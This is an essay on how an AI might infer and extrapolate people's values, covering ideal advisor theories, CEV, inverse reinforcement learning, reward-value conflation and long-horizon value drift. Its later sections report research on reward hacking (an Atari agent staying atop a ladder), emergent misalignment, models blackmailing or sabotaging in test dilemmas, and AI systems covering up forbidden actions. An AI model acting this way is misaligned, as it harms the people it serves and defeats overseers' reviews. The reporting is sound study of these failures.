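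Rosati's 1995 argument concerns the advisor's character. As Norlin (1995) explained in a review, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing whether to live attentively toward other people or stay stubbornly blind to their feelings means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, so an advisor who appreciated both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own from which to prefer one. Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

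Muehlhauser and crazy88 replied by replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they took from Bostrom. Their AI would extrapolate several versions of A, from different starting times and along different paths, and have them vote and trade with each other. No member of the parliament has to live more than one life, so the drug is unnecessary. The parliament also addresses another of Sobel's objections, that A's informed selves at thirty and at sixty may give conflicting advice.

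The members of a parliament of someone's possible selves could still misjudge their own lives, since none of them has lived all the others. If most of that person's possible lives would drive them mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. One reader asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept a vote as the final answer to conflicts of value between people.

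Yudkowsky questioned whether a person who has lived a life is always the right judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he did not want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. The advisor should know how strongly the addict wants the drug without wanting it too. He admitted he had no good idea how to build something that evaluates conscious experiences without having them.

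The reply works for heroin because nearly everyone already has a firm opinion of addiction. It is much less useful to somebody deciding whether to have children. Parents often feel a love they could not have imagined beforehand. An advisor who ignored that love, as Yudkowsky's advisor ignores the craving, might leave out the main reason for having a child. The AI therefore has to distinguish experiences that teach a person something from those that merely take the person over, and making that distinction is already part of choosing I.

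*Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's 1994 paper, outlines a way to avoid modeling so many lives. Researchers would look for whatever makes people's desires change as they learn more, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. Once they had a good theory of these causes, they could use it instead of consulting the advisors. But they would first have to decide which changes of desire to explain and which to attribute to distortion. They would also need to know how much autonomy a particular person should give up for intimacy.

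### An advisor who looks down on the person

Sobel also worried that an advisor accustomed to a far richer existence might conclude that A would be better off dead, as people sometimes think they would be after a severe brain injury. Death is occasionally the right advice, but this advisor would be biased because they would judge A's life by how far it falls short of their own.

Yudkowsky traced the bias to the way people tend to rate outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, with a loss hurting about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisor's life is worth 100, A's life 10 and death 0. From the advisor's position, A's life is a loss of 90, which at a factor of two feels like −180. An advisor who compared that feeling with the 0 of feeling nothing would recommend death. But experimenters can turn judgments of this kind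 into circular preferences, so the AI would have to convert them into consistent ratings of outcomes anyway, and those ratings would put A's life 10 above death.

Another commenter thought the advisor would never recommend death, because the obvious advice is to raise A to the advisor's own level. The AI must know how to do this, because it did so to produce the advisor. But A may not want to become the advisor, which makes the argument less reassuring.

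Even an advisor who respects A may care about things that A does not. Norlin describes Rosati's example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may see no reason to follow the empathetic advisor's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want her to. Rosati thinks this violates the requirement that a person's good connect with what the person cares about.

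Norlin replied that only very demanding idealization has this problem. If "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, the advisor remains recognizably the same person. He thought Rosati might accept such a view, since she wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin's limit would keep the *distance* between advisor and person fairly short, but it would also give up much of what a superintelligence could contribute. The CEV that Arbital describes goes well past this limit.

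### Why idealize at all

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 what entitles a subjectivist to improve anyone's desires. Sobel summarized the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. Checking the battery before reading the time makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would have a reason to change the battery. Likewise, a subjectivist who improves A's desires before consulting them seems to be adjusting them to an independent truth about what is good for A, and subjectivists deny that there is one.

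Lewis pointed out that people try to imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch answered that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent values. He also did not think it enough that idealized desires give more plausible results, since someone could construct many theories to produce the results they wanted. He conceded that subjectivists are in a better position if they openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel noted that many of them do.

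Sobel agreed that idealization helps people see something that is already there, but held that they see what an option would be like, not a fact about value. He compared idealization to finding out which ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester has the person clear their palate between flavors, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order, but needs no prior opinion about which flavor they should prefer. Similarly, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart because she imagines the marriage without realizing that they are incompatible. If she would still want to marry him after seeing what the marriage would be like, her wish would more truly be for that marriage.

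On this view, a person's informed desires need not be alien to them. Someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it already has a real connection to it. Travelers ask local people which restaurants are good without worrying that their new desires will belong to someone else. Enoch later replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer justifies some of CEV's idealizations better than others. It supports giving people more knowledge and a better imagination, because these improve their picture of what they want. But better self-control, or becoming more like the person one wishes to be, changes the person who has the wants. *Position* makes a related distinction, noting that CEV's "if we knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence. People can check both today against facts that don't depend on anyone's wishes, which they can't do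 with CEV's final output. The remaining improvements need a different justification, and Yudkowsky's is that people want to have them.

### Two good advisors who disagree

Yudkowsky's method for the glass of bleach is to separate what someone values from what they believe, replace their beliefs with the AI's, and run the decision again. This would be enough for any creature whose final goals were stored in one place, like the definition of winning in a chess program. But he expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. People's goals are mixed up with their habits, moods and beliefs, and the AI has to decide which of these to preserve and which to correct.

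Nadia, a hypothetical healthy mother of two, has until next month to decide whether to give a kidney to a stranger. One improved Nadia has the vivid information that Railton asked for. She has imagined in detail what years on dialysis are like, and the small risk to her own family seems minor by comparison, so she advises Nadia to donate. Another improved Nadia is calm, which is one reading of Harsanyi's condition. She knows the same facts, but she advises against donating because she treats a rush of sympathy as a reason to wait and gives most weight to Nadia's settled view that her children come first.

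More information will not resolve their disagreement, because neither advisor has a false belief. The vivid Nadia thinks the calm one is cold, and the calm Nadia thinks the vivid one has been carried away. An idealization could combine vividness with calm, but somebody would still have to decide how much the feeling may influence the judgment.

Using Nadia's present attitudes to choose which improved self to consult leaves her divided about how to decide as well as what to do, because she trusts her feelings on some days and not on others. Making present attitudes final also means that nobody can be mistaken about how to improve themselves. If a man never wants to hear an argument against his religion, his ideal self would never have heard one. It is also unclear why Fred's wish to be free of hatred should automatically override the hatred, since he has both desires.

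The improved Nadias cannot settle the matter either, because each will probably recommend her own way of thinking, whether vivid or calm. Such self-approval is weak evidence, since a skilled brainwasher could leave his victims convinced that brainwashing had improved their judgment. Nadia could appoint further improved selves to check each step, but those selves would need checking too. Ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years might make a mistake that a hundred copies would catch, and no number is obviously enough.

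Perhaps most reasonable idealizations would converge if they went far enough. Even if they don't, the improved selves they produce will agree about a great deal. For example, hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks. An idea can also be useful without being exact, just as the idea of a heap is useful even though nobody can say how many grains of sand make one. This reply suits CEV particularly well, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only on clear agreement. If Nadia's advisors disagree, the AI can leave the decision to her.

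Ideal advisor theories can also make people too passive about their own values. Suppose Nadia learns everything relevant and asks what she should do. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would choose if she were fully informed. But she is already fully informed, and there is no such choice to find until she makes it. At some point she has to decide rather than keep trying to predict her decision.

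Someone who learned that he would become cruel under apparently ideal conditions could take this as a reason to distrust those conditions and refuse to follow his ideal self. A forecast of what someone's improved self would think is useful advice, but each person still has to choose how much to trust it, and an AI that acted on the forecast would be making that choice for them.

### Too many ideal selves

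Idealizing a person removes bad options, such as drinking bleach, but it also adds everything the person would love if they knew about it. Some additions are harmless, such as pineapple, but others are whole careers and ways of life. If idealizing someone involves ten separate choices, each with two acceptable answers, it can produce up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ideal selves. Many of these may give the same advice, but some will not.

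Someone who cares about animals above all else might, after fully informed and consistent reflection, become a vet, a lobbyist or an arsonist who burns down slaughterhouses. The vet and the arsonist would horrify each other, although both developed from the same desires. A subjectivist cannot exclude the arsonist because arson is wrong, since that rule would come from outside the person's desires. Subjectivists may therefore end up with more conflicting options than people who believe in objective values.

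One option is to consult the ideal self closest to the actual person. But closeness might depend on how many desires the two share, how strong those desires are, or how long the person has had them, and these measures can conflict. People's desires are idealized because people are often mistaken about what they want, so it is odd to give an ideal self extra authority for resembling the mistaken one.

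The ideal selves could also vote. Under a Borda count with *n* options, each voter gives *n* − 1 points to their favorite, *n* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. Extreme options would probably lose, because few of the other selves would rank them highly. However, the actual person could never follow the election that produced the verdict, and the selves on the winning side might have voted for incompatible reasons. The person could reasonably feel no inclination to obey. This is awkward for subjectivists, who usually hold that a person's reasons must be capable of motivating them.

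A different solution has the actual person imagine surveying all their ideal selves and choosing one to trust. That self then decides what is good for the person, as a trustee acts for a beneficiary without taking orders from them. Although the person choosing is ignorant and inconsistent, every candidate is well informed and consistent, so the person cannot choose badly in those respects. They also cannot switch trustees whenever they like, because the commitments they have made since choosing will affect which ideal selves are available later. People already reason a little like this when they turn down a job because they dislike who they would have to become to succeed in it.

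The solution works only if the person would make a definite choice. If the lover of animals would choose the vet when introduced to the vet first, and the arsonist otherwise, it is still indeterminate which self the AI should consult. Nobody can meet a thousand ideal selves, so an AI using this method would have to predict the choice. The prediction would be least reliable for candidates whose values the person could not understand. Since the method allows the person to choose the arsonist, it cannot by itself determine what an AI should do in a world that contains other people.

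### Starting from the present self

Yudkowsky's answer to the question of which idealization to use was that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". In his stepwise procedure, A₀ is the present self, and each self Aₙ chooses the next improvement, Iₙ:

Aₙ₊₁ = Iₙ(Aₙ)

Besides removing the worst of the circularity, this gives some protection against brainwashing, since most people would refuse it as a first step. It also lets a subjectivist answer Enoch by saying that the AI improves A's desires because A wants it to. Rosati's objection is also weaker, at least early on, because each self cares about becoming the next. And A₁ can notice a mistake in I₀ and correct for it, which would be impossible if A₀'s attitudes were final.

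Nadia's case shows the limits of this answer. If she would choose vividness on Monday and calm on Tuesday, she has two possible first steps, which may lead to different people. Even if each self is glad to become the next, the first may be appalled by the twentieth. The AI can record the growing distance, but it still needs a rule for when to stop. Smaller steps also don't solve Sobel's problem, because some later self must still compare lives without having lived them all.

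The procedure also does not rest entirely on people's own standards. In the version on Arbital, the AI gives everyone's extrapolated self the knowledge that the AI has, including people who would rather not know, such as the man who avoids arguments against his religion. Yudkowsky could reply that a volition that depends on ignorance is not worth following, and many people would agree, but that is the programmers' judgment about what counts as an improvement.

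### Small and large idealizations

Every reasonable choice of I gives the same advice to the person who asked for orange juice. Whether they were vividly informed, calm, or merely free of false beliefs, they would take the lemonade once they knew there was no orange juice. The correction doesn't change their tastes or how they make decisions, and they can confirm it themselves as soon as someone explains it.

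A large idealization lacks both advantages. Each further change to a person's sympathies, self-control or way of weighing principles against feelings is another point where reasonable idealizations can diverge. The person also becomes less able to check the result. Someone who knew everything a superintelligence knows might value things that people today have no concepts for. If they said these things were far more important than happiness, nobody could easily tell whether they had discovered something or made a mistake.

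The size of an idealization depends little on how many facts the person learns. Someone could memorize every train timetable in Europe and want the same things as before, while learning one fact about who their parents were might change what they want from the rest of their life. The size also depends little on how far off the outcome is. The grandparent who learns that fees are shrinking a newborn's education fund is planning almost two decades ahead, and any version of that grandparent would move the money. Nadia's decision requires a larger idealization, even though she has to answer the hospital next month.

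## How small errors about values grow with the horizon

Before an AI can improve its model of Nadia, it needs to know what she values now. This is difficult even with no extrapolation, when the AI consults her as she is. A small mistake here may hardly matter for a task that ends this afternoon, but it can ruin a plan that runs for decades.

### What behavior leaves open

Most of the evidence about people's values comes from their behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that use behavior to infer a reward function, which scores situations and actions by how much the person wants them. Many of these methods assume that people choose the best available option, apart from random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine.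 A method that treats such biases as preferences will learn the wrong values.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore separated what a person wants from how they act on it. R is the person's reward function. The *planner*, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. The *policy*, π, is what the person would do in every situation. The three are related by

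p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R, which is like trying to identify two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. Someone who sees Fred open box A could explain his choice in at least four ways.

| What Fred wants (R) | How he acts on it (p) |
|---|---|
| The diamond | He tries to get what he wants, but has guessed the wrong box. |
| Box A, whatever is in it | He always takes what he wants most at that moment. |
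| Anything except box A | He always takes what he wants least. |
| Nothing at all | He opens box A regardless of what he wants. |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. More observation does not help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI with no further assumptions could therefore do great harm while trying to help. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

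When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that preferring the simplest does not solve the problem. The last three explanations in the table need little more than a list of what Fred does, so their programs are about as short as any can be. A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If p and R explain the behavior, so does a person who wants −R and pursues the reverse of whatever they want. The two minus signs cancel and add almost nothing to the program's length.

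The claim that sensible explanations are longer has been argued for but not proved, and all these results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The main conclusion does not depend on either. To learn values from behavior, an AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. For example, it might assume that people who sincerely regret a choice probably made an error. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. But they don't always agree. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways, and even the order of the questions can change what someone reports about their own values.

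The four accounts of Fred all predict the same behavior from him, but they differ on what anyone should do for him. An AI that only had to imitate Fred would not need to choose between them. Imitation may be enough for fetching a drink, which people do every day, but nobody has ever run a civilization for a thousand years, so an AI given that task would have no behavior to imitate. It would have to rely on R and on whatever assumptions it used to find R.

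### Helping someone whose preferences go in circles

Sometimes no consistent R exists, as with the diner whose pizza preferences form a circle. Experimenters can produce such preferences in real people by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Arbital points out that a helper can still let the diner choose the toppings and concentrate on making sure that the pizza isn't poisoned, since the diner's preference on that point is clear. It would be unhelpful to refuse all assistance because the diner has no utility function, to serve green peppers because the helper likes them, or to serve a vegetarian pepperoni because the vegetarian would like the taste best.

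Inconsistency does more damage over a series of choices. Suppose the diner starts with mushrooms and a waiter offers to exchange them for pineapple, then the pineapple for onions, then the onions for mushrooms, charging a dollar each time. The diner accepts every offer and ends up with the original pizza, three dollars poorer. After 300 exchanges the loss is $300. If the waiter can stop making offers at any point, the waiter also decides which pizza the diner gets. A helper can avoid this at dinner by offering all three toppings at once, but many long-range decisions arrive one at a time, and nobody can present all the possible futures at once.

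### When a means becomes an end

Even a consistent person can be misread. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case a good assistant would cook more vegetables, and in the second it would look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical result about what happens when an AI confuses terminal goals with instrumental ones.

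Their setting is an agent that moves between a finite number of states. The *reward* r(s) is how much the person wants state s for its own sake. The agent should choose the policy with the highest average reward per step over an unlimited time, and r\* is the best average that any policy can achieve. The *value* of a state also counts what the state leads to. It is the total reward, above or below r\* at each step, that an agent can expect if it starts in that state and acts as well as possible:

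V\*(s) = E[(r(S₀) − r\*) + (r(S₁) − r\*) + (r(S₂) − r\*) + …], with S₀ = s

(The exact definition discounts later steps and lets the discount shrink to nothing, so that the sum is well defined.) Vegetables may have low reward for Alice and high value. An AI *conflates* reward and value if it pursues a mixture of the two,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

where β, the degree of conflation, lies above 0 and at most 1. Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant makes no difference.

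Their example has three states. In the *common state*, which has a reward of 0, the agent can try to leave, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. When it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. After one step at the terminal goal, it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

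This example uses invented numbers, M = 100 and ε = 1/98, to show the effect of a slight conflation. A full circuit then lasts 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state. The next table gives each state's reward and value, with the common state's value set to 0, and the mixture for a conflation of 3%.

| State | Reward | Value | Mixture with β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
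| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.0 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The mixture looks almost identical to the true reward, but under it an agent earns about 1.02 per step by repeating the circuit and 1.9 per step by staying at the instrumental goal. An agent that maximizes the mixture will therefore stay there for good. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible average, when it could have had 0.99 by repeating the circuit or 0 by doing nothing. With these numbers, a conflation of just over 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues proved more generally that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the mixture is the worst one for the person once M is large enough and ε small enough.

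The harm depends on how thoroughly the agent optimizes. If it were choosing only between making the circuit and doing nothing, the mixture would correctly favor making the circuit. The harm arises when the agent finds a third policy that no person would think of recommending, because people see the instrumental goal only as a step toward something else.

The same small error also does more harm over a longer horizon. With the same numbers, if the agent starts at the instrumental goal and knows that its task lasts ten steps, its best plan under the mixture is to stay for nine steps and move to the terminal goal for the last. This gives a true total of 91, while going straight to the terminal goal would give 99, plus a small chance of a second visit. If the task lasts 500 steps, the agent stays for 499 and ends with a true total of −399, when it could have reached about 590.

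Common training methods can produce this conflation. In one method, people compare short clips of behavior, and the AI looks for rewards that explain their choices. The method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, but people also care about where a clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people compare single moves in this way, and their comparisons link all the states, an AI with unlimited data will learn the value function instead of the reward function. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

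In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing, and one agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In an older experiment, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and it rode around the destination in circles.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when the agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can often revisit some state with high value and unusually low reward. They also doubt that learned rewards in real systems ever match their exact definition of conflation. Rewarding progress does not always cause harm, since Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can reward intermediate steps without changing which policies are best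 by constructing the rewards in a particular way.

Many long-range goals seem to meet both conditions. The grandparent saving for a newborn's education can pay for it only once but can add to the fund every year. An AI that valued the growing balance even partly for its own sake would give what looked exactly like good advice during the child's first ten years, but it might later find a reason each year to delay paying the fees.

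Petersen (2020) explains in *Machines learning values* that an instrumental goal contains a belief about how to achieve something further, so experience can correct it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to protect its queen because that usually helps to win, and it will sacrifice the queen when doing so wins the game. If it valued the queen for its own sake, no game could teach it to stop. A subgoal learned from people today also depends on today's circumstances. An AI that carried the subgoal into the far future without the belief behind it would keep pursuing it after it had stopped serving any purpose. Narrow value learning deliberately adopts people's subgoals, but for tasks short enough that the circumstances hardly change.

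### Errors over many steps

A toy calculation shows how a small risk of error at each step can accumulate over a long plan. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error about the person's values, that the errors are independent, and that one error spoils the outcome. A plan with n steps then succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten steps and about 0.7% for 500.

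Now let the person review the work after every ten steps. If a block contains an error, the person finds and repairs it with probability c. The chance that all 50 blocks end up correct is

(1 − (1 − c)(1 − 0.99¹⁰))⁵⁰

| Chance that a review repairs a faulty block | Chance that the 500-step plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 95% |

Regular correction helps a great deal, but only if the reviews are very reliable. It also delays the problem without removing it. With reviews that succeed 95% of the time, a plan of 5,000 steps is back to a 9% chance of success.

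In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) recommends this kind of correction, in which the AI keeps learning what people want while it acts. King Midas would have been better off with a genie that stopped to ask, "are you really sure? even food?" Midas could have answered at once. People would find it harder to say which institutions should exist in a thousand years, so frequent questions help less when they concern the distant future.

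The weakest assumption in the calculation is that errors are independent. An AI usually relies on the same model of the person at every step, so its errors may share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance at the start that the AI has misunderstood the person, and no other source of error. Any given step still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the 500-step plan succeeds 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, every step is wrong in the same way, for example because the AI has mistaken a means for an end.

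Errors can also make later errors more likely, by leading the AI into situations unlike those it learned from. If the chance of error rises from 1% to 2% after the first ten steps, the 500-step plan without reviews succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts. But many real mistakes are harmless or easy to undo, which the calculation leaves out. It also treats the person's values as fixed, although they may change over a long plan.

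Short-term reviews can all miss the same error if it becomes serious only over a long horizon. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to go one minute without washing their hands, then gradually longer. An AI that had learned to value the one-minute successes for their own sake could repeat them forever instead of curing the patient, since a cure would end them. A supervisor who reviewed any single session would see sound therapy, and would have to compare sessions over months to notice the fault.

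### How far trained values carry

When an AI learns its values in training, its chance of error in a new situation depends partly on how closely that situation resembles those it was trained on. Researchers can measure *generalization*, or how trained behavior carries over to new situations, in today's language models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes training as fairly reliable in familiar situations, but notes that results elsewhere have repeatedly surprised researchers. One surprise was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other ways.

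*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that this spread has limits. Before the bad training, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on test prompts with its activity on the training prompts. In all twelve settings, the less a test prompt resembled the training data, the less the bad behavior later appeared. If good behavior fades in the same way, a model could act on its trained values in ordinary conversations but lose them in the unfamiliar situations a long plan might lead to.

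In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether better training could prevent this. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, an older language model from Anthropic, in fictional dilemmas where it could serve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it further, to about 1%.

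Training on examples that resembled the test much less, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well. It reduced the rate to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the advice was essential. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than its successors in very different situations.

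These results are good evidence that some trained values carry over from giving advice to taking action. They are weaker evidence about how errors grow with the horizon, since each test is a single fictional episode and an agent stuck on the equivalent of a ladder could pass them all. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in other scenarios.

Like Fred's choice of box, examples of good behavior can be consistent with more than one set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The documents seem to serve partly as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, because they favor one explanation of the examples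 over another. Someone still has to write the documents, and any mistake in them will affect how the model interprets everything that follows.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, where training on near copies of the test had the same defect, but it suggests that the methods that generalized well have not solved the problem. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had sometimes tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Both make errors harder for a reviewer to find. In the toy calculation, if the chance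 that a review repairs a faulty block falls from 99% to 95%, the 500-step plan fails more than four times as often.

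## Predicting values that change over decades

The fifteen-year-old who tries to settle how she will want to live at seventy can go wrong in two ways. She may misjudge what she values now, or she may judge it correctly and then become someone who values something else. Call her Ines. If an AI estimates her present values and projects them forward unchanged, its error is the sum of two parts:

estimate − values at seventy = (estimate − values at fifteen) + (values at fifteen − values at seventy)

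More evidence about the young Ines and better assumptions about her biases can reduce the first bracket to zero, but they don't reduce the second. If Ines gives up her plan to become a diver after learning that she has a weak heart, perhaps only an instrumental value has changed. The case is harder if she knows what a life of diving would be like and no longer cares for it.

### What people expect of their future selves

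The simplest way to forecast Ines's values is to ask her how she expects to change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, concluded that she would probably underestimate how much. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness. Some participants described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be ten years later. They then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life.

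In the values study, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as hedonism, success and security. At every age, participants expected their values to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over the past decade. The gap narrowed with age but was still there among those over fifty. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band play in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see the band that was their favorite ten years ago play in the coming week.

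The older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey that had measured the same adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the measured figure was 0.52, the remembered figure 0.51 and the predicted figure 0.65. This suggests that people remembered past change accurately but underestimated future change. Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the American survey used a different personality test and that nobody had followed the people who made the predictions. Quoidbach and colleagues did no such check for values. Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people know how their old favorite band turned out and may have already seen it many times.

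The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler problem, which the science writer David Berreby reported. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 40% chance that her favorite food will change within ten years, and the same chance for her favorite music, hobby, vacation and best friend. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same. But if the five are independent, the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. She can answer "the same" five times without underestimating how much she will change. Quoidbach and colleagues had collected these answers on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let people express doubt. On that scale, the effect remained but was only about a third as large. They also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and again people predicted less change than others remembered.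 Ellenberg's objection therefore probably explains only part of the result.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Both groups underestimated how much they would change, mostly because they failed to predict changes for the worse. On one personality measure, scored from 0 to 100, students whose scores later fell by 12 points on average had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of nearly 8.

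These figures need some caution because a person's questionnaire scores can change even when the person has not. When another group took this five-question test twice within two weeks, their scores correlated at about 0.80. The correlation for a ten-question test was 0.92, and that test was the only measure in the study that did not show people generally underestimating change. Some of the change that the students failed to predict may therefore have been noise in the test.

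Later work also suggests the illusion depends on who is predicting and what they predict. In the four studies of *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, but Chinese participants expected about as much. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* reports that people nearly always underestimated change in their personality but usually did not underestimate change in their sense of identity. Remembered change is also an unreliable standard for judging predictions. Over thirteen years, participants in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less.

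An AI trying to extrapolate Ines's volition should not rely on her own predictions of how she will change, and it should expect her to find a correct forecast implausible, especially an unflattering one. But the AI cannot infer from this how much her values will change, or whether a change will last.

### Switching back and forth, or settling down

Suppose that Ines can hold one of two views, for instance that family duty comes before personal freedom, or the reverse. Each year there is a 5% chance that she switches from whichever view she holds to the other. The chance that she holds today's view n years from now is

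½ + ½ × (1 − 2 × 0.05)ⁿ = ½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ

Predicting from her view today is at first much more accurate than a coin toss, but that advantage shrinks each year by a tenth of what remains. If she can instead move from duty to freedom but never back, the chance that she has moved after n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Years ahead | Change in either direction: chance that she holds today's view | Change in one direction: chance that she holds the new view |
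|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 67% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 92% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |

If views can change in both directions, a forecast for the fiftieth year is worthless. If they can change in only one direction, the forecast is least reliable after about fourteen years, when the two views are equally likely, and then it improves. The yearly chance of leaving today's view and the horizon are the same in both columns. The two-way forecast fails because the process has no end point toward which it converges, and a longer horizon makes the forecast worse only by giving such a process more time to run.

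Most real cases probably lie in between. If Ines has a 5% yearly chance of moving from duty to freedom and a 1% chance of moving back, in the long run she will favor freedom five-sixths of the time, whichever view she starts with. An AI could do reasonably well by predicting that she favors freedom. But it would have to know the two rates, and new ideas or deliberate changes to her own mind could alter both.

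If millions of people switch views independently, as Ines does in the first case, their overall split is easier to predict than any one person's view. About half will hold each view in fifty years, and an AI could predict that share very accurately. But the prediction would not help CEV, because an evenly divided population has no coherent wish on the matter. If people switch together because they influence one another, even the overall share becomes hard to predict.

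Convergence also makes a forecast easier without making the destination any better. Dementia changes people in one direction, and so does effective propaganda.

### How settled adults' opinions are

Survey data can partly show whether real people resemble the switching Ines, but two answers from each person are not enough. Suppose Ines never changes her view but has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer each time she is asked, because she is tired or misreads the question. Two of her answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The switching Ines gives the same answer two years apart exactly as often, but the two cases differ over longer gaps.

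| Time between two answers | Agreement if her view switches | Agreement if her view is fixed but her answers are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 4 years | 82.8% | 90.5% |
| 50 years | 50.3% | 90.5% |

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this difference to study 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They predicted each person's third answer, y₃, from the first two:

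E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

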